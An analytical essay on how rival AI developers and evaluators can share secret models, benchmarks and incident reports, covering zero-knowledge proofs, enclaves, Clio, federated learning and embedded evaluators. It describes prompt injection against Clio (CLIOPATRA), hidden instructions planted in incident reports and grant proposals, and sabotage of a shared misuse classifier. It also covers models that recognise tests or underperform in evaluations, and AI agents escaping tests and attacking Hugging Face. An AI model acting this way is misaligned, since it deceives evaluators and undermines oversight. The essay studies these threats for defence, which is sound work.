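*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to benchmark scores. The developer proves that the model produced each answer, then publishes the proofs with the score and the hash of the weights. A user who later doubts an answer from the public service can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. The service can reply at once and supply the proof afterwards, which the paper calls "predict, then prove". If a developer used another model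 for one request in ten, just 30 random challenges would expose it about 96% of the time.

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested was nanoGPT, with 250,000 parameters. One proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte file of preparatory data. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds for a model of that size on a laptop. Other systems now handle models tens of thousands of times larger. The table combines South and colleagues' result with figures from a review by Xia and colleagues. A dash means that the review lists no proof size.

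| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 s per 2,048-token input | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69–0.94 s per token | — |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | About 0.30 s per token | — |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion parameters | 131 s per 512-token input | — |
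| Attestable (vendor's claim) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to a proof of a benchmark score, since it shows that committed weights reach a claimed value on test texts that an auditor chooses. But its team added up timings of separate operations on made-up numbers rather than proving a whole audit of a real model.

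A blog post by Attestable, a company unrelated to the similarly named Cambridge prototype, claims a speed at which proofs for a thousand 500-token answers would take under three hours. No reviewers have checked the claim, but *Sable* (2026) makes it more believable, because its measured rate for Qwen2.5-32B works out at roughly 0.02 seconds per token. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, so it isn't a zero-knowledge system. It cites FlashProve, which does hide them and proves a much larger model at a similar rate for each parameter in use.

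*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version for commercial APIs, in which the developer commits to the weights when it publishes the model. The encoded weights take up about 32 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 32 terabytes of storage, which is a lot, but a company that runs such models could afford it.

Other researchers save work by checking only a random part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this method to Llama-2-70B in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights and activations to the checker, which a developer with a secret model would not accept for long.

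The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still calls systems such as DeepProve early-stage infrastructure, not a drop-in replacement for ordinary model serving. The results from later that year suggest that speed may soon be a smaller limitation than the fact that the developer must read the prompts to run the model on them. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore protect the weights, but it does not make an evaluation double-blind. It suits public benchmarks, prompts that the evaluator is willing to use only once, and spot checks on a public service.

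### A model that recognises the test

None of these methods detects a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. The weights are the same in the test and in public use, so the hashes match and every proof is valid. Similarly, the Volkswagens whose software detected emissions tests were the same cars that people drove on the road. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations among the problems with current audits, but their design would sign such a model's score like any other.

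The methods also can't detect that a model has memorized a public benchmark. But if evaluators find signs in a model's activations that it has recognized a test, they can use a matching hash to confirm that the finding applies to the model the public uses.

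## Can transcripts and incident reports be analysed when no participant may read them?

The four developers can learn from a total that they had 10 incidents, but to prevent the next one they need to know what went wrong. That information is in incident reports and transcripts, which also contain model details, victims' names and awkward admissions. None of the four will let the others read theirs.

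A fixed query is often little use on transcripts and incident reports, because investigators usually find the right question only by reading. For example, nobody would think to search for real companies that share a name with a fictional target until one case had turned up. People also describe the same event differently. A might write "sandbox egress misconfiguration", C "the agent was able to browse" and D "environment fault", and a search for any of these phrases would miss the other two.

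Testing an analysis on substitute data first helps only partly, as with the mock data in the Christchurch project. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to the real conversations.

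### A language model as the reader

A language model can handle varied wording and doesn't need an exact query. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, argue that a capable model could therefore act as a trusted intermediary. The participants agree on a model, an instruction, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. The model reads everyone's material in a sealed environment and releases only a permitted output. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can output only "yes" or "no".

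The argument assumes that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, that participants can verify which model and instruction are running and what information can leave, and that the model is good enough at the task and has no hidden purpose. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions are only partly achievable today. For example, they found no built-in mechanism on the H100 and H200 to guarantee that the card retains nothing, so an operator may have to switch the machine off and on between uses.

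They also concede that the guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones. A proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody can write one for "what caused this incident?". For small, well-defined problems, a cryptographic protocol is safer and probably more efficient. In their test, Gemini 1.5 Flash checked whether colourings of a thousand random graphs followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when asked to write a program that did the checking. Newer models are much stronger, but it still makes sense to have the model read the text and an ordinary program do the counting.

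Another of their suggestions is relevant to the Google pilot, in which AVERI could not inspect Gemini's proprietary functions. A public model could read such code inside the enclave and report whether the code broke the evaluator's conditions. They call this a soft guarantee, but it would have given AVERI more evidence than Google's description alone.

### Showing a secret in order to sell it

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what a secret is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay once he has seen it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent and the two bargain. The enclave releases the invention and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they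 don't.

The paper is a mathematical model of this arrangement, not a built system. Let $\omega$ be the invention's value with investment and $\alpha\omega$ its value to the inventor alone. Without protection, the investor could take whatever the inventor revealed, so the inventor reveals nothing and is left with $\alpha\omega$. In the enclave, the agents split the gain from the deal equally, which gives a price of

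$$P = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\omega.$$

If an invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 without, the price is 70 and the investor gains 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, provided the agents serve their owners perfectly and the secret is not worth more than the enclave can protect. They propose raising that limit by splitting the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that stealing it requires collusion and risks punishment. If the secret is worth more than the limit, the inventor would reveal only part of it.

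They then allow for mistakes. The investor sets a budget its agent cannot exceed, and the inventor's agent rejects low offers. In one example, where the most valuable invention is worth 1, the investor expects to gain until payment errors reach 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget. The calculation assumes that errors don't grow with the invention's complexity, which is doubtful.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why reading a document can be better than getting proof of selected facts about it. A buyer who asks only whether something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. If the buyer could see it first, they would know what else to ask.

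The scheme could suit two developers that have each discovered a new way around safeguards and would trade if the other's discovery were as good. It suits incident reports less well, because a successful deal reveals the whole secret. C worries about rivals reading its reports at all, and payment would not remove that worry.

### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Companies already use models to read private text on a large scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without people reading them. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and software groups similar summaries. Another model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description. The system then arranges the groups into broader categories.

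The system protects users in four ways. It instructs the model to omit private information when writing summaries and again when writing descriptions, drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and uses a final model to remove any description that still reveals something private. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a formal guarantee such as differential privacy is hard to apply to rich text, so they relied on tests. The system put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right category, and when they checked 5,000 real ones, they found no group that exposed private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

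Clio found problems that nobody could have seen in a single conversation, including a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. But it runs on Anthropic's servers. Although it protects users' privacy from analysts and readers, it would not hide one developer's reports from another developer that ran the system.

The system is now called Anthropic Insights. In the 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each used it to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only categories and counts, after Anthropic's staff had reviewed every category. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. However, the team linked one category to a popular open-source project because the description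 had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

### An attack with planted conversations

A model that reads other people's text may follow instructions hidden in it, an attack called prompt injection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used this against a local copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations into WildChat and simulated an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and some symptoms. The attacker added conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the group's description reveal the target's illness.

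In a version built on Qwen models, with one known symptom and 1,000 conversations, the attack extracted the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost always right when it did. With Claude models, it did so in 17% of cases and was always right. Larger collections gave more protection. With five known symptoms, the share for Claude models fell from 26% at 1,000 conversations to 2% at 100,000. The main experiments left out Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable.

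Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An outsider would not know when the sampling took place or what the researchers were asking, and the planted conversations would have to survive random selection from an enormous volume. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the design of a study. (Kairouz works at Google and helped to build the alternative described below.)

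Anthropic's defence would not help the four developers, because each would know the question and the date, the reports would not be a random sample, and one participant might supply half of them.

### Releasing only counts

Google's system avoids this weakness by never releasing the text its model produces. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. A participating phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service in an enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in enclaves. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Another program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy counts.

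*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model reads one upload at a time and the software resets it afterwards. An instruction planted in one transcript can therefore change only that transcript's topic. Even a question designed to single out one person would fail, because the noise hides any single contribution. The paper counts each upload as one contribution, while the blog post describes protection for a whole user.

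The privacy-relevant code is public and outsiders can rebuild it, which was not true of the operating system in the Gemini pilot. The system still depends on AMD's enclaves, and Cheu and colleagues exclude side channels from its protection. That exclusion matters because the attack in *SparSEEty* (2026) recovers both prompts and answers from models in processor-based enclaves by watching memory accesses. The attack works if the serving software skips parts of the calculation to save work.

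Model size is another limit. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's production system runs without GPUs, handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and would struggle with models above 20 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model can recognise a shopping list but may misread a long hacking transcript. Pour Demain's trial, which ran a 744-billion-parameter model in an enclave, suggests that developers could use a model that is much better at analysing transcripts.

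Counting also requires categories. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) adds noise while grouping conversations and extracting keywords, and a model then writes descriptions from the results. The summaries are readable and have a formal privacy guarantee, but the method needs many conversations, so it would not help four developers with ten reports.

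### Sorting ten incident reports

Developers A, B, C and D could combine parts of these designs. They choose a model and an instruction, check the enclave's attestation and upload their ten reports. The model reads each report separately and writes one sentence about its cause. It then reads the ten sentences and proposes a short list of causes. Finally, it rereads each report and picks a cause from the list, and an ordinary program counts the choices. Any cause that only one developer reported goes under "other". The enclave releases the last column of this invented table, erases the rest and shuts down.

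| Cause | A | B | C | D | Released total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test machine had internet access | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Real organisation shared the fictional target's name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The developers now know that most of the incidents had the same cause, even though they described it in different words. They can raise the shared cause with the contractor without showing anyone a report.

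D could try to cheat by hiding an instruction in one of its reports. While the model reads reports separately and picks from a list, the instruction affects only D's own entry, which D could have falsified anyway. The risk is greater when the model sees all ten sentences, because an instruction that survived into D's sentence could make the model put C's secrets into the name of a cause. A list written in advance would prevent this but would miss causes nobody had thought of. As a compromise, a person all four trust could approve the model's list before it leaves the enclave.

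Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, addresses the same problem with applicants who hide instructions in grant proposals. His design strips out invisible text, looks for phrases that resemble commands and records what it finds, though he considers the problem unsolved. Safety transcripts would be harder to screen, because many contain real attack prompts, and a filter that removed these would also remove the evidence being analysed.

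A summary can also identify its source without any attack. If only C runs tests in a particular programming environment, a cause that mentions that environment identifies C. Using short, plain labels and dropping causes that only one developer reported both reduce this risk.

Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Anthropic warns that errors are difficult to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It removed one question from Oxford's results because the question's wording had probably misled the model. Claude also tends to find a problem whenever a question asks for one, so the list of causes needs an "unclear" option. Here, though, every report has an owner who can read it. The enclave could show each developer the causes assigned to its own reports and accept objections before it releases the totals. C might object only to the causes that embarrass it, so the program should publish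 how many entries changed.

### Whose model does the reading?

A would be reluctant to let C's model read A's reports, even in an enclave, because C might have trained the model to judge C's failures leniently. As Bicakci notes, attestation does not show whether a model judged well. If C kept the weights secret, the others also could not test the model freely.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that full attestation in practice restricts participants to open models. The four could choose an open model from a company outside the group and test it on invented reports first. But D could also test its planted instructions on a private copy until one worked. Running two unrelated models and comparing their answers would make both bias and manipulation easier to notice, and would take little extra computation for only ten reports.

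### Training a shared misuse classifier

Developers might also want to train a shared classifier that flags attempts at misuse, using the attack prompts each of them has seen. Federated learning lets them do this without the prompts leaving their own systems. Each developer trains a copy of the same classifier on its own prompts and sends only the changes in its weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the updated classifier, and the process repeats many times.

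The changes can reveal the prompts. Take a simple classifier that works from a list $x$ of how often each word occurs in a prompt. It estimates a probability $p$ of misuse, and the correct label $y$ is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise. After training on one prompt at learning rate $\eta$, the word weights and the constant term change by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y-p)\,x, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(y-p).$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, so the coordinator can recover every word count in the prompt. Real updates combine many prompts and use more complicated classifiers, which makes reconstruction harder but does not rule it out.

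The developers could use secret sharing to add up their changes, so that the coordinator sees only the sum. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a service that combines this kind of cryptographic addition with enclaves to reduce the trust needed in any one party. Adding noise could also hide individual prompts, but hiding the kinds of attack that C suffers most would take far more noise.

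However, secrecy makes sabotage easier. D could send changes that teach the classifier to ignore a certain attack, and nobody would see that they came from D. The group could limit the size of each contribution and test every new version on an agreed set of attacks, but a subtle change might still get through.

Cheu and colleagues mention that large-scale analytics across users' devices has helped improve the language models in Android's keyboard. In that case, one company coordinates a great many phones. If four rival companies ran a joint analysis, each would have far more influence on the result than a single phone does, and they would first have to agree on what counts as misuse.

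The developers could instead train the classifier on all the prompts inside one enclave, if their lawyers allow the prompts to leave their premises. The slowdown from confidential mode would be tolerable for a small classifier, and the program could check every developer's labels against the same rules. Federated learning is more useful where privacy law or customer contracts require the prompts to stay on each developer's machines.

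## When is a trusted intermediary the better choice?

Instead of building an enclave to read their ten incident reports, A, B, C and D could hire people to read them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that firms routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, penetration testers and potential acquirers under carefully controlled terms.

### People who could read the material

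A merger between competitors is probably the closest parallel. The companies need to know whether the deal makes sense, but competition law limits what they can tell each other before it closes. They often set up a clean team of outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with a few employees who have no say in prices or sales. The team reads both companies' contracts and costs but tells the managers only its conclusions, such as how much the merged company would save. The four developers could similarly have two outside lawyers and a retired engineer read the reports in a locked room, agree on a list of causes and leave their notes behind. A clean team suits a single question because it can disband once it has the answer.

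A standing neutral body could do this kind of work repeatedly, and METR has already tried something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies that later disclosed the escapes from Irregular's tests. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

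According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary, the companies also gave METR non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies decided which of their non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control. METR therefore studied non-public evidence from four rivals without showing any company another's private report, which is close to what the hypothetical developers want.

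A government institute can also handle classified material, if its staff have security clearances and work in approved buildings. It could test a model with prompts based on secret knowledge of weapons, which a private evaluator usually could not see. Such institutes already have some access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and with the UK's AI Security Institute. But a developer may hesitate to give its incident reports to a government that could later regulate or sue it, especially if that government is foreign.

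### What came of the September pledge

Evaluators can also work inside a developer. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work itself. The choice was questionable because Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

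In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. No other evaluator has this level of access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and that Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still request the removal of certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

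Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports a stricter rule, under which Anthropic's employees may not share those kinds of information with METR at all. If that is right, the evaluator is not told the architecture even under the most open arrangement.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, and they fall well short of what Altman promised. It chose four assessors:

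- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
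- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that it will also publish what it discovers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

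OpenAI also limits assessors' conversations with its staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

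In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes a rule that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Judging by these terms, Anthropic has largely kept its pledge and OpenAI has not. What METR manages to publish about Anthropic will be better evidence than the terms.

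### What people can do that an approved program cannot

An enclave runs only the program that everyone approved, but a human intermediary can pursue a new question when something odd turns up. CAISI's testers, for example, at first thought a finding about an OpenAI system was harmless, but they followed it up.

A human intermediary can also question staff. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Von Arx says of such interviews, "They help you find your blind spots." In the invented example, an intermediary who doubted A's count could question A's staff and ask to see the logs.

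Some problems also take judgement to notice. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. An enclave could have averaged the responses correctly and kept each one secret, but the average would still have been weak evidence.

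A small team can sometimes start within days, because nobody has to write or review any software first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the outside investigators' report to 26 August. But speed depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI took just over nine weeks to turn Altman's promise into signed agreements, and Transluce's people were not due to start until early December.

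### Copying, capture and poaching

Unlike an enclave, a person can't erase what they have read. Contracts can forbid people to share what they know, but these contracts sometimes fail. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A locked room would prevent that kind of leak, but an engineer could still remember an architecture that fits on one page.

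Courts can also order intermediaries to hand over their notes. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". With lawsuits like this under way, C's lawyers would be wary of any outside body that kept copies of C's five incident reports. If an enclave sorted the reports and then erased them, it would leave no copies to hand over. A court could still get the originals from C, so the public would not lose any evidence.

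The people best qualified to judge a developer's secrets are also the people its rivals would most like to hire. A rival might even buy the organisation they work for. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned it down. People also move from developers to intermediaries. MINT Research notes that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. That experience is valuable, but a developer might not want a rival's former manager to read its incident reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes them in its protocols.

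Capture is harder to prevent with a contract. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and Transluce is not being paid for its OpenAI pilot, but both rely on the developer for access and computing power. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might not be invited back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to appeal to.

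A developer's own staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

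The amount of material can also overwhelm human readers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell comments that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A clean team that gives most of its reading to an AI model is more like an enclave, because both have to deal with the model's mistakes, but the team can still choose which passages to check and what to ask next.

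Somebody also has to oversee the intermediary. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, outsiders have to rely on what evaluators disclose about themselves. Transluce, for example, has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

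### Why an enclave still needs contracts and procedures

According to the paper on the 2026 Gemini pilot, legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck for enclaves. An intermediary also requires a legal agreement, but the parties don't have to review any code. With an enclave, they must review the code again whenever it changes. This extra work makes more sense for a test that an evaluator will run on every new model than for a question that four developers ask once.

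The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has set out how technology, procedures and contracts could together protect a developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and was supported by Google. It compares types of access, including questioning a model, reading its weights and changing them, with seven security risks. (The summary counts six types of access and the main text seven.) Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rate permission to change the weights as the most dangerous.

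The table gives examples of the controls they recommend for six of the risks.

| Risk | Technology | Procedure | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model | Enclaves; systems that block exports | Session logs; staff screening | Intellectual-property clauses; duty to destroy data |
| Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Differential privacy; access limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of queries | Ban on logging answers to train a copy |
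| Someone gets round the safeguards | Isolated environments for further training | Time limits; coordinated disclosure | Responsible-disclosure agreements |
| Someone exposes material by accident | Enclaves; data-loss prevention | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Someone steals an evaluator's login | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches |
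| Access continues after the test | Automatic expiry of logins | Termination checklists | Expiry clauses |

The seventh risk is that someone tampers with the model, for example by planting a back door. Surprisingly, the framework's list of controls has no separate entry for this, even though Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the weights dangerous.

The framework makes developers solely responsible for every technical control, while developers and evaluators share responsibility for all the contractual controls and most of the procedures. This division suits the framework's aim of protecting the developer's secrets, but it does little for an evaluator that wants to hide its prompts. For example, the framework would let the developer host the enclave itself, as Google did.

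### Who is supporting secure evaluation

The US government has started to support the technical route. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March, under which CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and later software to study how evaluators can test AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, so developers could still decline to use the methods.

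AVERI's proposals give more weight to people. Brundage and his co-authors define four levels of audit assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more non-public information so that they rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

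These proposals also combine human readers with technology. A few auditors could read some of the material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and an AI model could summarise whatever was too sensitive to show them.

### Choosing an arrangement

A trusted intermediary is the better choice when nobody can write down the question in advance, or when somebody has to check that the parties are answering honestly. Technical methods are better for a fixed question that the parties will ask many times, and for secrets so valuable that no compensation under a contract could make up for a leak.

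Embedded evaluators would be useful for the four-developer count even if they never met. The evaluator inside A could check A's count against A's logs and sign it, and evaluators at B, C and D could do the same for theirs. The developers would then add the signed counts by secret sharing, so each evaluator would know only one developer's count. If one organisation had evaluators inside all four developers, it could add the counts itself, but it would then know every developer's count, including C's 5.

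Embedding does not help to hide a benchmark, because the evaluators would still run their prompts on the developer's computers.

The table is a judgement based on the evidence about each technique. The second column gives the simplest arrangement that would probably work, and the third gives a stronger or mixed one.

| Joint work | Least demanding arrangement | When that is not enough | Whom participants must trust in the simple version |
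|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up private figures | Secret sharing between the developers' own computers, or a lawyer they all trust if they need only one total | Evaluators check and sign each count, then the developers add them by secret sharing | Each other to enter true counts, and the lawyer if they use one |
| Matching private lists | Private set intersection, if the entries match exactly | A clean team or a model in an enclave compares entries with different wording | Each other to enter genuine lists |
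| Testing a model with a secret benchmark | The developer's API and a contract, if the evaluator will use the prompts only once | An enclave on a neutral cloud for reusable prompts, or a jointly guarded site for classified ones | The developer to provide the right model and not to misuse the prompts |
| Reading raw findings | A clean team that reads the reports and releases only an agreed list of causes | A model in an enclave sorts large collections, and people investigate the unclear cases at each developer | The clean team to keep the secrets and judge fairly |
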